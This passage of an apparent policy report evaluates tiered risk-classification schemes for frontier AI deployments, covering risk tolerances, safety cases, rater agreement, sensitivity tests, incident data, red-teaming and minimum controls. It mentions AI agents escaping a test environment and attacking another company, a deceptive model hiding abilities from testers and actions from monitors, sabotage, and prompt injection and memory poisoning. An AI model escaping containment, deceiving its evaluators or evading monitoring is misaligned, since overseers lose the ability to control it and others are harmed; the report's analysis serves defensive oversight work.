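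The Oxford group wanted governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos et al. and Koessler et al. also consider regulators the proper authority. Companies know the technology best, but they would be setting a limit on risks that fall mostly on other people. Until a regulator acts, a company's published risk tolerance is better than a hidden one, because people can at least dispute it.

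### When the inputs are guesses

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for this arithmetic. In the example for P, the experts chose 50 attempts a year and an added chance of 0.0002. Suppose they could say only that there are between 10 and 200 attempts a year, and that P adds between 0.00002 and 0.002 to the chance that each succeeds. The risk without safeguards would then be between 0.0002 and 0.4 catastrophes a year, and safeguards would need to stop half the attempts at the low end and 99.975% at the high end.

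This range is too wide to determine how strong the filter should be, but even the lowest estimate is twice the tolerance, which rules out releasing P with no safeguards. The added chance varies by a factor of 100 and the number of attempts by a factor of 20, so a careful experiment with novices might narrow the range more than a better count of would-be attackers.

Anterola and colleagues find that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion in harm, whether cybercrime costs the world $100 billion or $1 trillion a year. This conclusion also holds if AI-assisted defence cancels three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other common crimes, which lowers the central total from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Their estimates of how many attacks AI adds are guesses too, but at the $67.9 billion total they would have to be about 68 times too high to reverse the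 conclusion. The finding that access for vetted customers adds less than $1 billion is much less robust. The top of that range is $0.63 billion, so a modest error in the assumed quality of the vetting could raise the harm above $1 billion.

Safety margins deal with part of the remaining doubt. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger margins where measurement is poorer and where the tier is higher. With a tenfold margin, P's cut-off would fall from 0.000002 to 0.0000002, and the required strength at 0.0002 would rise from 99% to 99.9%. This would protect the public if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of 50. But a margin also puts some harmless deployments under strict controls. The developer should justify its size by citing a source of error, such as the gap between its own test results and those of outside testers.

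A safety case can include evidence that isn't reflected in a probability. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers make in safety cases: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

The safety argument for P's original model could rely partly on inability, since the model can't guide a novice through the laboratory work. After the switch to a stronger model, P would need a control argument. Q would need one too, because it clearly has the access to do damage. Once a model like Q's can automate substantial research, METR's draft requires a safety case before the developer uses it internally. The case must show that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration, and both a governance board and an outside organisation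 must approve it. An alignment argument for Q would be weak at present. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method for giving strong assurance about a large language model's behaviour.

A safety case for each deployment suits tiered schemes because it can include details that a general cut-off leaves out. The case for R could describe its customers, its target lists and how quickly the developer can disable a stolen account. An assessor can then challenge each claim separately, which is easier than arguing about whether the cut-off should be 0.0002 or 0.0003.

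But a safety case can't replace the tolerance. If P's developer argues that its filter stops "nearly all" serious attempts, a reviewer still has to know whether 99% is enough. Without a tolerance, the reviewer has to decide after seeing the result, with a finished product waiting for approval. Writing down a rough tolerance before testing begins makes it harder for the developer to settle for whatever its safeguards achieve.

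## Testing whether the scheme works

Even with a tolerance written in advance, a developer can apply a tiered scheme faithfully and still protect the wrong deployments. Two competent assessors may put the same deployment in different tiers. The tier may depend on a weight or cut-off whose exact value nobody could justify. The scheme may put dangerous deployments in low tiers and harmless ones in the top tier. Even if the tiers are right, the required controls may not work.

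Each of these failures needs its own test. If a scheme put every deployment in the top tier, assessors would always agree and the results would never change, but the developer would learn nothing about which deployments are more dangerous.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two assessors separately sort the same 100 deployments into a top tier and a lower one. They agree that 15 belong in the top tier and 65 in the lower one. Assessor A alone puts another 15 in the top tier, and assessor B alone puts the remaining 5 there. They agree on 80 of the 100, so their observed agreement is 0.80.

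Some of that agreement would happen by luck. A puts 30% of deployments in the top tier and B puts 20% there. If both had assigned tiers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on the top tier 6% of the time (0.30 × 0.20) and on the lower tier 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.80), for an expected agreement of 0.62. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the assessors achieved:

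kappa = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.47 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the assessors agreed on only 15 of the 35 deployments that at least one of them put in the top tier.

Kappa is harder to interpret when one tier is rare. If each assessor put 5 of the 100 deployments in the top tier and they agreed on 2, their observed agreement would be 94% but their kappa only 0.37. A developer should therefore publish the counts along with the kappa.

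On a scale with more than two levels, kappa also depends on how heavily the calculation penalises large disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged seven mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on two. Kappa is 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally, and 0.74 if a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one. The researchers chose the second method before comparing any ratings, which is good practice, and published both figures. With only seven items, agreement on one more would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87.

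*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) had four raters classify 87 requirements in the EU AI Act. Their overall agreement, measured with a multi-rater version of kappa, was "substantial" in every category of requirement, but the figures for individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most on duties to keep documents and least where they needed expert judgement to recognise an AI-specific risk. Risk ratings for frontier AI depend heavily on that kind of judgement, so assessors will probably agree less on loss of control than on whether a log exists.

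Neither study asked people to rate deployments. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) came closer by having experts label 2,285 AI incidents by cause, subject and the EU AI Act's four levels of risk. Pairs of experts reached a kappa of 0.74, but they may have agreed because they were reviewing the same labels proposed by a language model. In a fair test, assessors record their own rating before they see anyone else's, including a model's.

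Zhang and colleagues tested five language-model set-ups based on Qwen3 and Kimi K2 models. The set-ups chose the same risk level as the experts for only 50% to 54% of incidents, although they got the timing of the harm right more than 91% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a developer should test any model against independent human ratings before letting it choose a tier.

To test a scheme like the one applied to P, Q and R, the developer could give two teams the same register entries and test results, then calculate kappa for their agreement on each threat dimension separately. Comparing only the final tiers would miss serious disagreements. If one team rated R 4 for cyber and 2 for loss of control, and the other reversed those ratings, both would put R in the top tier but choose different safeguards.

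High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If the register leaves out one of Q's permissions, both teams will rate Q too low. Some test cases should therefore require assessors to inspect the deployment themselves.

### Unclear classes in the EU AI Act

Most evidence on how people apply risk classes comes from the EU AI Act. The Act classifies systems mainly by intended use, banning some uses and imposing heavy duties for "high-risk" ones. These classes differ from tiers for catastrophic risk, but both require someone to apply general wording to a particular system.

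The German organisation appliedAI published an early attempt, *AI Act* (2023), in March of that year, while negotiators were still working on the law. appliedAI classified 18% of the systems in its sample as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not tell which class the other 40% belonged in. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

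*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that classifications also depended on who made them. The computer scientists recognised some high-risk cases that the legal scholar missed, and vice versa. A frontier scheme has the same problem when an engineer understands what Q can change but not how an attacker would exploit it. Having two assessors from different fields is worth the cost, at least for high ratings.

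appliedAI's work grew into a public database. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database September 2024* (2024), it held 641 systems, the first 106 of which appliedAI had classified before March 2023. The institute warns in *Risk Classification Database* that it used the criteria of 2023, before lawmakers added a filter that takes some systems out of the high-risk class. Missing details about the systems caused some of the unclear results, so clearer legal wording could not have settled every case.

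After the Act came into force, the institute classified 628 German start-ups by their riskiest use case, using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks (*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*). Of these, 69 start-ups, or 11%, did not fit conclusively into any class. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The unclear share had been 40% in 2023, but the sample, the method and the law had all changed since then, so the drop does not show that the classes had become clearer.

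For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built a web tool that turns the rules in the Act's final text into a series of questions, and 78 employees of one large company applied it to their own AI systems. Eleven worked with the researchers present. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 had trouble deciding whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment of their system. The Act lists 20 such laws, and few engineers know them all.

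In the supervised sessions, people struggled with basic terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". Several also misread the questions on banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system, but the Act's test is what the system is for. Assessors of frontier deployments could make the opposite mistake. Someone used to the EU's classes might rate R by its purpose, which is defence, and overlook what a thief could do with it. Each question in a frontier scheme should state whether it covers misuse.

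Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often raters agreed or how many answers were correct, so their study explains why people disagree but not how often. Participants opened definitions and examples more than any other form of support. Only six of the 67 looked up the expert contact, although the group rated having one very highly.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, after an original deadline of February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Frontier developers can avoid a similar wait for examples by publishing example ratings with the scheme, including a few borderline cases and the reasons for each decision.

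### Small changes in ratings, weights and cut-offs

Even when assessors agree perfectly, a trivial adjustment may change the tier a scheme assigns. A sensitivity test measures this by re-running the scheme many times with slightly different inputs and counting how many deployments change tier.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* publishes the scores of its seven example agents on all twelve features, which is enough data for a small test. The table compares ARC's rule, which in effect takes the highest rating, with a plain average, using illustrative cut-offs of 1.5 for the medium tier and 2.0 for the high tier.

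| Change | Results checked | Tier changes under ARC's rule | Tier changes under the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one rating up or down by one step | 114 | 8 | 19 |
| Double the weight of one feature | 84 | 0 | 5 |
| Move one cut-off up or down by 0.1 | 28 | Does not apply | 3 |

ARC's rule is more stable here because it uses the highest rating, which doubling a weight doesn't change. Under the average, four of the five tier changes caused by weights affect the physical agent, such as a vehicle, which scores 1.92. Doubling the weight of autonomy, authority to act, blast radius or reversibility lifts it into the high tier. Its medium tier therefore depends on weights that reasonable designers could choose differently.

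The test also shows which ratings need the most care. Four of the eight changes under ARC's rule come from the data sensitivity rating. For example, a knowledge assistant moves from medium to high if its documents count as "regulated" instead of "confidential". ARC acknowledges that users may interpret the scoring differently, and a clearer definition would help most for data sensitivity.

P, Q and R can go through the same test. If the top tier starts at 4, Q and R each belong in it because of a single rating, and lowering that rating by one step would move the deployment out of the top tier. Their developers should spend most of the assessment time on that rating. Whether R's biological rating is 1 or 2 would not affect its tier, although it could affect its biological safeguards.

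A more thorough version uses the range recorded beside each rating. The assessor draws a value from every range, works out the tier, and repeats this thousands of times. P's manipulation rating could be 2 or 3. If both are equally likely and the other ratings stay fixed, P's highest rating is 3 in about half of the draws and 2 in the rest. Reporting that split is more honest than reporting only a 3, even if the cautious rule applies the measures for 3.

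Lambros and Wilson (2026) used this approach in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* on a well-known ranking of security risks in software built on language models. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, produces the ranking, and Lambros and Wilson help lead the project. They combined a vote by about 29 practitioners with data on past incidents, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight, and drew 16,000 versions of the ranking. Two risks almost always came near the top, but their order depended on how the data were combined. The bottom four were too close to separate. Lambros and Wilson therefore reported three groups instead of ten exact positions.

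Designers of tiers should do the same with deployments near a cut-off. If a deployment changes tier in 40% of the draws, the scheme can't reliably place it, and a person has to decide. However, a stable result can still be wrong. ARC's transaction agent stays in the medium tier under every change of weights, even though its rating of 1 for the authority to act is doubtful.

### Comparing tiers with recorded harm

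If higher ratings mean greater danger, higher-rated deployments should cause more harm than lower-rated ones with the same safeguards. Lambros and Wilson tried a similar comparison for OWASP's risks. They collected 6,639 usable incident records, mostly from databases of software flaws, and had three language models sort them by type of risk. They then corrected for the models' mistakes and compared the resulting ranking of risks with the experts' vote.

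The expert ranking and the incident-data ranking hardly matched. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, ranked first in the expert vote but twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote and second in the data.

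The experts could still be right. Developers defend heavily against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks may reach public databases. Poisoning an agent's long-term memory ranked fourth in the vote and sixteenth in the data, probably because the threat is too new to have left many records. Misinformation ranked high in the data largely because of a database of news reports about deepfakes. Many of those reports describe harm done with AI rather than a flaw in a language model.

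The labels were also unreliable. Of the incidents that the models assigned to a category, the share that belonged there ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst. Lambros and Wilson call the experts' ranking robust, partly because four frontier models that relabelled a sample did not improve on the order from the incident data. This is evidence that the incident order does not depend much on which model applies the labels, but it provides little evidence about whether the experts are right.

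The result for prompt injection shows a difficulty for any tiered scheme. Strong safeguards on top-tier deployments should prevent incidents there, so after a few years a successful scheme might record most of its incidents in the middle tiers. Someone comparing tiers with harm could then conclude that the ratings were useless. The comparison should therefore also include blocked attacks and near-misses, which show danger even when the safeguards hold.

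Raw counts also mislead because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a count depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. If reports of P's misuse double while its use grows fourfold, the rate of reported misuse has halved. Similarly, P might have 50 incidents among millions of users and R only two among 20 customers, but each R customer is far more likely to be involved in one.

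One of their cases shows how hard the counting is. They searched an incident database for conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases of harm, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the twelve were about individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were composite reports, one of them based on a company's own statement about its users.

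Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, and not classifying a trend when the evidence is too weak. Developers can do this better than outsiders because they know how many people use each deployment. Laws don't yet give outsiders the same information. Incident reports under California's and New York's laws cover only severe events at a few developers, and neither law requires anyone to publish them.

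### What the incidents suggest

Individual incidents can still expose faults in a scheme. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face. The deployment was internal, with tools and no outside users. On the 1-to-4 scale, it would plausibly have rated 4 for cyber and at least 3 for loss of control, which would have put it in the top tier.

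Of the nine minimum controls, restricted network access clearly failed, and monitoring did not lead anyone to stop the agents in time. OpenAI later replayed the incident with improved monitors, and the results support including monitoring among the minimum controls for internal tests.

Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations of 2026 point to another of the nine controls, the check before each new test environment goes into use. Evaluations of capable agents with tools would belong in a high tier for the same reasons. The check should cover the environment's network limits, because it is meant to catch faults such as a wrong setting.

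A third case, cited by ARC, involved outside users. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. A coding agent that customers can direct at other systems would plausibly rate 3 or 4 for cyber. Basic access control offers little protection because a spy can open an account like anyone else. Misuse monitoring matters more, and it should be judged by how quickly it detects such a campaign.

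The scheme gives a sensible answer in all three cases, but that is weak evidence that it works. Anyone who knows that an agent attacked another company will find reasons to rate it 4. Even the judgement about which control failed depends on what investigators emphasised afterwards.

A fairer test would hide the outcome. Someone outside the assessment team could collect the register entries for ten deployments that later had serious incidents, as they stood the day before, and mix them with 90 that had none. Assessors would then rate all 100 without knowing which were which. Suppose they tried two schemes, with these invented results:

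| Scheme | Incident deployments in the top tier | Other deployments in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 |

Scheme B catches one more incident than Scheme A, but its top tier holds 91 deployments, too many for reviewers to examine closely. Scheme A looks better unless the incident it misses could have been catastrophic. The test needs recent cases that the assessors have not read about, so developers have good reason to share old register entries with one another.

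Selection bias in incident records is harder to deal with, because people know about an incident only if someone detected it and chose or had to disclose it. A developer with good monitors may therefore appear more dangerous than one with none. The most severe harms, such as a pandemic caused with AI's help, have not occurred, so we can't use incident records to check whether the cut-offs for them are right. Evidence for those cut-offs has to come from experiments and tests of the safeguards.

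### Testing the controls

Putting a deployment in the correct tier only helps if that tier's safeguards work. *Red-teaming* tests these safeguards by having people or AI systems attack the deployment as a real adversary would. The testers need a clear goal, such as getting P to give dangerous help in biology or making Q change a system outside its task. They should also know how the safeguards work, because some attackers will find out.

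The number of attempts limits what a test can prove. Suppose P's safeguards must stop 99% of serious attempts. Twenty failed attempts would be encouraging, but safeguards that stop only 90% would also block all 20 about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts without a success, or about 3,000 if the required figure is 99.9%.

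These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers do. An attempt here means a group's whole campaign, which could take testers weeks. No developer can run 3,000 of those, so red-teaming alone cannot justify a claim of 99.9%. To support that claim, the developer would have to test each safeguard separately and show that they do not fail together. If one safeguard stops 99% of attacks and another stops 90% of those that remain, the combination stops 99.9%, but the second adds nothing if the same trick defeats both.

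Independent evaluators, such as the AI Security Institute, have no product launch at stake, so they are less tempted to stop testing after a good result. They need enough time, access to versions with fewer safeguards, and freedom to publish their general findings. The developer should agree in advance which results would delay the launch, since otherwise it can treat any weakness as something to fix later.

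Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so developers also need evidence from real use, which a staged trial provides. R's developer might start with 20 customers and secretly run ten test accounts that behave like attackers. The share that misuse monitoring detects within an hour, say nine out of ten, measures how well the control works amid ordinary traffic. The developer can repeat the test at 200 customers, when reviewers have more alerts to read and may work more slowly.

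A trial can also compare two versions of a control. Suppose Q's developer wants to know whether a new approval rule prevents harmful changes. It could randomly choose half its engineering teams to start using the rule a month before the others, then compare how many changes each group had to reverse. Both groups would keep the existing safeguards. Removing a safeguard from some users to measure its effect is unacceptable where one failure could cause severe harm, even though it would give a clearer answer.

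Ratings and controls need testing together because a safeguard can improve an overall score without removing the main danger. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored five open-source AI projects on how feasible various attacks would be, then rescored them as if certain controls were at full strength. One project's total fell from 324 to 266, but the worst attack remained just as feasible because the controls that mattered for it were not among those strengthened in the rescoring.

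### How far published schemes have been tested

Most proposals for scoring AI risk include examples, but these don't test whether the scheme works. ARC's seven profiles, for instance, are hypothetical. Its designers describe the scores as illustrations of typical deployments, not results from systems they assessed. The profiles show that the rule can place different agents in different tiers, but not that independent users would choose the same scores or that agents in the high tier do more harm.

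*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) derives 29 groups of vulnerabilities from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. This gives it a better basis than a list written from memory, but the same incidents cannot also serve as an independent test of the categories. CORTEX scores risk by multiplying likelihood by impact and adjusting the result for factors such as the setting and the governance in place. It then uses simulation to show how uncertain the final score is. The simulation does not provide an independent test either, because it shows how the score varies under the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true.

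Huang, Halak and Kang went furthest in checking the logic. They proved that their rules always produce a result within the scale, and that strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible. ARC or a company framework could use a similar proof to rule out some of the reversals that affect risk matrices. But in their re-runs, the researchers raised the control scores themselves, so attack scores could only fall or stay the same. They also tested real engineering changes, such as automatic security scans. Those tests show that the method responds to actual improvements, but not that attackers succeed less often, and the researchers say they do not try to predict incident rates.

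Their method reduces disagreement but does not remove it. The same control scores always give the same result, but a person still has to inspect the files and score each control from 0 to 3. The kappa test would apply to that scoring.

| Scheme | Evidence so far | A test that would add most |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Seven hypothetical profiles | Separate teams score the same real agents |
| CORTEX | Categories built from over 1,200 incidents | Scores for systems whose later incidents played no part in the design |
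| Huang, Halak and Kang | Proofs about the rules, and trials on five projects | Attack attempts on the projects before and after the changes |
| OWASP list | Comparison with 6,639 incident records | The same comparison with better labels and data on use |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing their loss-of-control formula against outcomes, but only in simulations they built around the formula's own factors.

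The schemes can still be useful. A hospital choosing between two agents may find ARC's twelve questions helpful because they draw attention to permissions and data that a buyer could overlook. The hospital should treat the tier as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement.

### Checks by outsiders

A developer that designs the scheme, rates its own deployments and tests its own controls can repeat the same mistake at every step. Outsiders can begin with the published documents. The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to twelve company frameworks cover four areas:

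| Area | Median score |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% |
| Treating risks | 21% |
| Governance | 20% |

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed yet, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would apply. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often left companies free to decide later whether to take important steps, including pausing development.

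The scores reflect companies' documents rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. They published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so another team could score the same documents separately and measure the agreement. A low score is still informative, because if a framework does not say what the company will do at a cut-off, outsiders cannot later check whether the company did it.

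Governments can examine the models themselves. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In August, De Mooy reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. Participation is voluntary, but she argues that companies comply because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

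Although the criteria were not visible, the consequences listed by De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, include a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. There were no published rules for choosing the organisations, about 100 in total, that had access to models under the process. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses models, to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

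Some secrecy is justified, because if the government published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities the reviewers had found. But if the whole process is secret, nobody outside can check whether reviewers agree, whether small changes alter their decisions, or whether the models they delay are more dangerous. A bank or hospital that relies on a model also cannot prepare for a shutdown without knowing what might cause one.

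De Mooy points to export controls as a better model. For decades, the US government published the technical limits that triggered a review of encryption and computer hardware, while keeping its own methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the reviewers examined, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were.

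Most of these proposals would make the review easier to test without helping an attacker. Her suggestion to release a model by default when the review time runs out is less convincing for the top tier, because a developer could benefit from answering the reviewers' questions slowly. If the reviewers have not finished, it would be safer to allow a short extension with written reasons, or to release the model only to vetted customers.

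The agency could also measure its consistency at little cost. A second team with security clearance could rate a sample of models without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the agency could publish how often the two disagreed about the need for restrictions. Developers could then see how much their result depends on which team reviews them, without the agency revealing anything about a particular model.

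## Does a minimum plus tiers do better than a single score?

A tiered scheme can pass every consistency test and still cost more than the harm it prevents. The obvious alternative is a single score, which takes less work to produce and explain. A developer can add minimum controls to either a single score or a risk profile, so a fair comparison needs four designs: a single score and a risk profile, each with and without minimum controls.

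| | No minimum | With a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | One number decides the tier and its measures. A deployment scored too low gets no protection. | A deployment scored too low still has logs, limited permissions and a working stop. |
| Risk profile | Each rating selects measures for its own danger. A danger rated too low gets no measures. | The measures fit each danger, and the minimum still applies where a rating is too low. |

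Q and R show how each change should help. If the top tier starts at 3, R's plain average of 2 keeps it out, but a profile still counts its 4 for cyber. If Q's assessor overlooks a permission and rates loss of control too low, a profile can't help, and only the minimum would still apply.

### What the minimum is worth

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 deployments, of which 100 are truly high-risk. Its assessors identify 80 of them and miss 20. Without controls, each high-risk deployment has an expected loss of 100. The full top-tier controls reduce that loss by 90%, and the minimum controls alone reduce it by 50%.

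Without a minimum, the expected losses from high-risk deployments are

80 × 10 + 20 × 100 = 2,800.

With a minimum, they are

80 × 10 + 20 × 50 = 1,800.

The minimum saves 1,000 units. If there are no false alarms, the low tier holds 920 deployments, of which 900 are harmless and 20 are misses. The top tier's measures already include the minimum controls, so the minimum adds cost only for those 920. It therefore pays for itself if it costs less than 1,000 / 920, or about 1.09 units, per low-tier deployment. If one unit is $100,000, the limit is about $109,000.

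| Change to the example | Saving from the minimum | Highest cost worth paying per low-tier deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.09 |
| The minimum removes only 10% of the loss | 200 | 0.22 |
| Assessors miss 5 deployments instead of 20 | 250 | 0.28 |
| The expected loss is 1,000 instead of 100 | 10,000 | 10.87 |

The case for a minimum depends on how many dangerous deployments the assessors miss, how much harm those deployments could do, and whether the controls still work when a deployment is misclassified. A developer with excellent assessors and mild risks should keep its minimum controls very light. The example somewhat understates the benefit because it leaves out any ordinary harm that access controls and logs prevent in the 900 harmless deployments.

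We can use the same example to compare all four designs. Suppose ten of the 20 misses happened because an average hid a severe rating, as with R, and the other ten because a rating was wrong, as with Q. A profile would catch only the first ten.

| Design | Missed | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 20 | 2,800 |
| Single score with a minimum | 20 | 1,800 |
| Profile | 10 | 1,900 |
| Profile with a minimum | 10 | 1,400 |

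The profile with a minimum has the lowest losses, but the benefits of the profile and the minimum partly overlap. Adding a minimum reduces losses by 1,000 under the single score and by only 500 under the profile, where the limit on the minimum's cost falls to about 0.55. Adding the minimum to a single-score scheme would achieve 1,000 of the total reduction of 1,400.

False alarms could also change the ranking. If the profile put 100 harmless deployments in the top tier, and full measures cost 10 each, the extra expense of 1,000 would exceed the 900 that the profile saves without a minimum. A well-designed profile limits this expense because a false alarm about cyber risk triggers only the cyber measures.

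### When one mistake defeats both

The 50% in the example has to hold for the missed deployments, and the minimum may work worst on those. Suppose the register leaves out Q's permission to change a training system. The assessor reads the register and rates Q too low. An administrator uses the same register to decide which systems need logs and which connections to block, so the training system gets neither, and much of the minimum fails too.

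A deceptive model could have the same effect by hiding its abilities from testers and later its actions from the monitor. A rushed launch could too, if the team guesses the ratings and skips the shutdown drill.

If such a cause accounts for ten of the 20 misses and makes the minimum useless in those cases, the saving falls from 1,000 to 500. The minimum is then worth at most 0.54 per low-tier deployment.

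Developers can reduce this overlap by giving the minimum its own sources of information. The platform can block unlisted connections for every deployment, including those missing from the register, and record actions on the training system itself instead of relying on someone to list Q as a user. To measure the remaining overlap, a tester could create a copy of Q in a closed environment, leave one permission out of its register entry, and let assessors rate it as usual. Attackers would then try to make the copy do damage with only the minimum in place. The share of attempts stopped would be a much better estimate of how well the minimum works when a register entry is incomplete than a figure from well-documented deployments.

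### Scores and decision trees in software security

A long-running dispute in software security resembles the choice between a score and a profile. Organisations have more software flaws than they can fix, so they must choose which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 by combining how easily an attacker can exploit it with how much damage that would do.

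Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, who became prominent critics of CVSS, have complained that too many organisations use the base score to judge their own risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. That score describes the flaw and not the organisation, much as a model's score leaves out the deployment. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues also criticise the formula, which they say has non-intuitive features that the CVSS specification does not justify.

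The institute's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree. In the version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure, an analyst judges whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how badly it would affect the organisation's mission and the public. These judgments lead to one of four instructions, from "Track" (fix the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). SSVC also produces a single label rather than a full risk profile, but it does so without arithmetic.

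*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS, SSVC and two other systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. CVSS and SSVC agreed no more often than they would by chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0). Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

Neither system clearly won. Attackers were known to have exploited 13 of the 600 flaws, and CVSS scored 12 of those at 7 or higher. But it placed more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so a high score was not much of a distinction. SSVC's results depended heavily on the question about mission and public well-being, which each organisation answers for itself:

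| Assumed impact on mission and public | The 13 exploited flaws under SSVC |
|---|---|
| Low | None in the top class |
| Medium | 8 in the top class |
| High | All 13 in the top class |

SSVC's success at the medium setting looks better than it was. All eight flaws in its top class were known to be exploited, but the researchers had used the same public list of exploited flaws to answer SSVC's first question, so the list used to check the classification had also helped produce it.

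*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers shut down in 2015. SSVC put 621 of 659 records in its lowest class and only two in its highest. That would give a small team a very short list, but the study doesn't test whether the list was right, because it has no data on which fixes would have prevented harm. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the four systems.

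Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the scoring systems into one weighted score, although they concede that different weights can produce substantially different priorities. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging because it could add to the confusion. They would rather have each organisation interpret the scores in light of its own systems. Their advice suits frontier AI better because nobody has the data to choose the weights there.

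The dispute is a good reason for a developer not to rely on one score alone, but it isn't evidence that separate questions prevent more harm. Separate questions also leave room for judgement. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which considers such systems for attacks on language models, warns that SSVC's qualitative questions may produce inconsistent answers. For Q, the question of what its permissions let it change can move a flaw from the bottom half of the scale to the top. A scheme in which one question matters that much has to specify who answers it and on what evidence.

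### What basic security controls achieve

Evidence about minimum controls is more encouraging, though much of it measures what the controls should do in theory. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, sets a minimum plus tiers by dividing its 153 recommended safeguards into three groups. It recommends that every organisation adopt Implementation Group 1, which contains the cheapest and easiest safeguards, and that those with more sophisticated attackers or more sensitive data add the other two.

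CIS (2021) listed the techniques attackers use in five common types of attack, then checked which safeguards defend against each technique. It found that Group 1 defends against 77% of the techniques and that all the safeguards together defend against 91%. For ransomware, the figures are 78% and 92%.

These numbers suggest that the first group provides most of the protection. But CIS was assessing its own product, and it counted the techniques covered, not the attacks stopped. Covering 77% of techniques could mean stopping fewer than 77% of attacks, because an attacker may need only one uncovered route, or more than 77%, because an attack that needs several steps may fail if a defender blocks one of them.

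The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to a minimum without tiers. It sets the same five controls for organisations of every size: firewalls, secure settings, user account management, malware protection, and prompt security updates. A second certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of the same controls.

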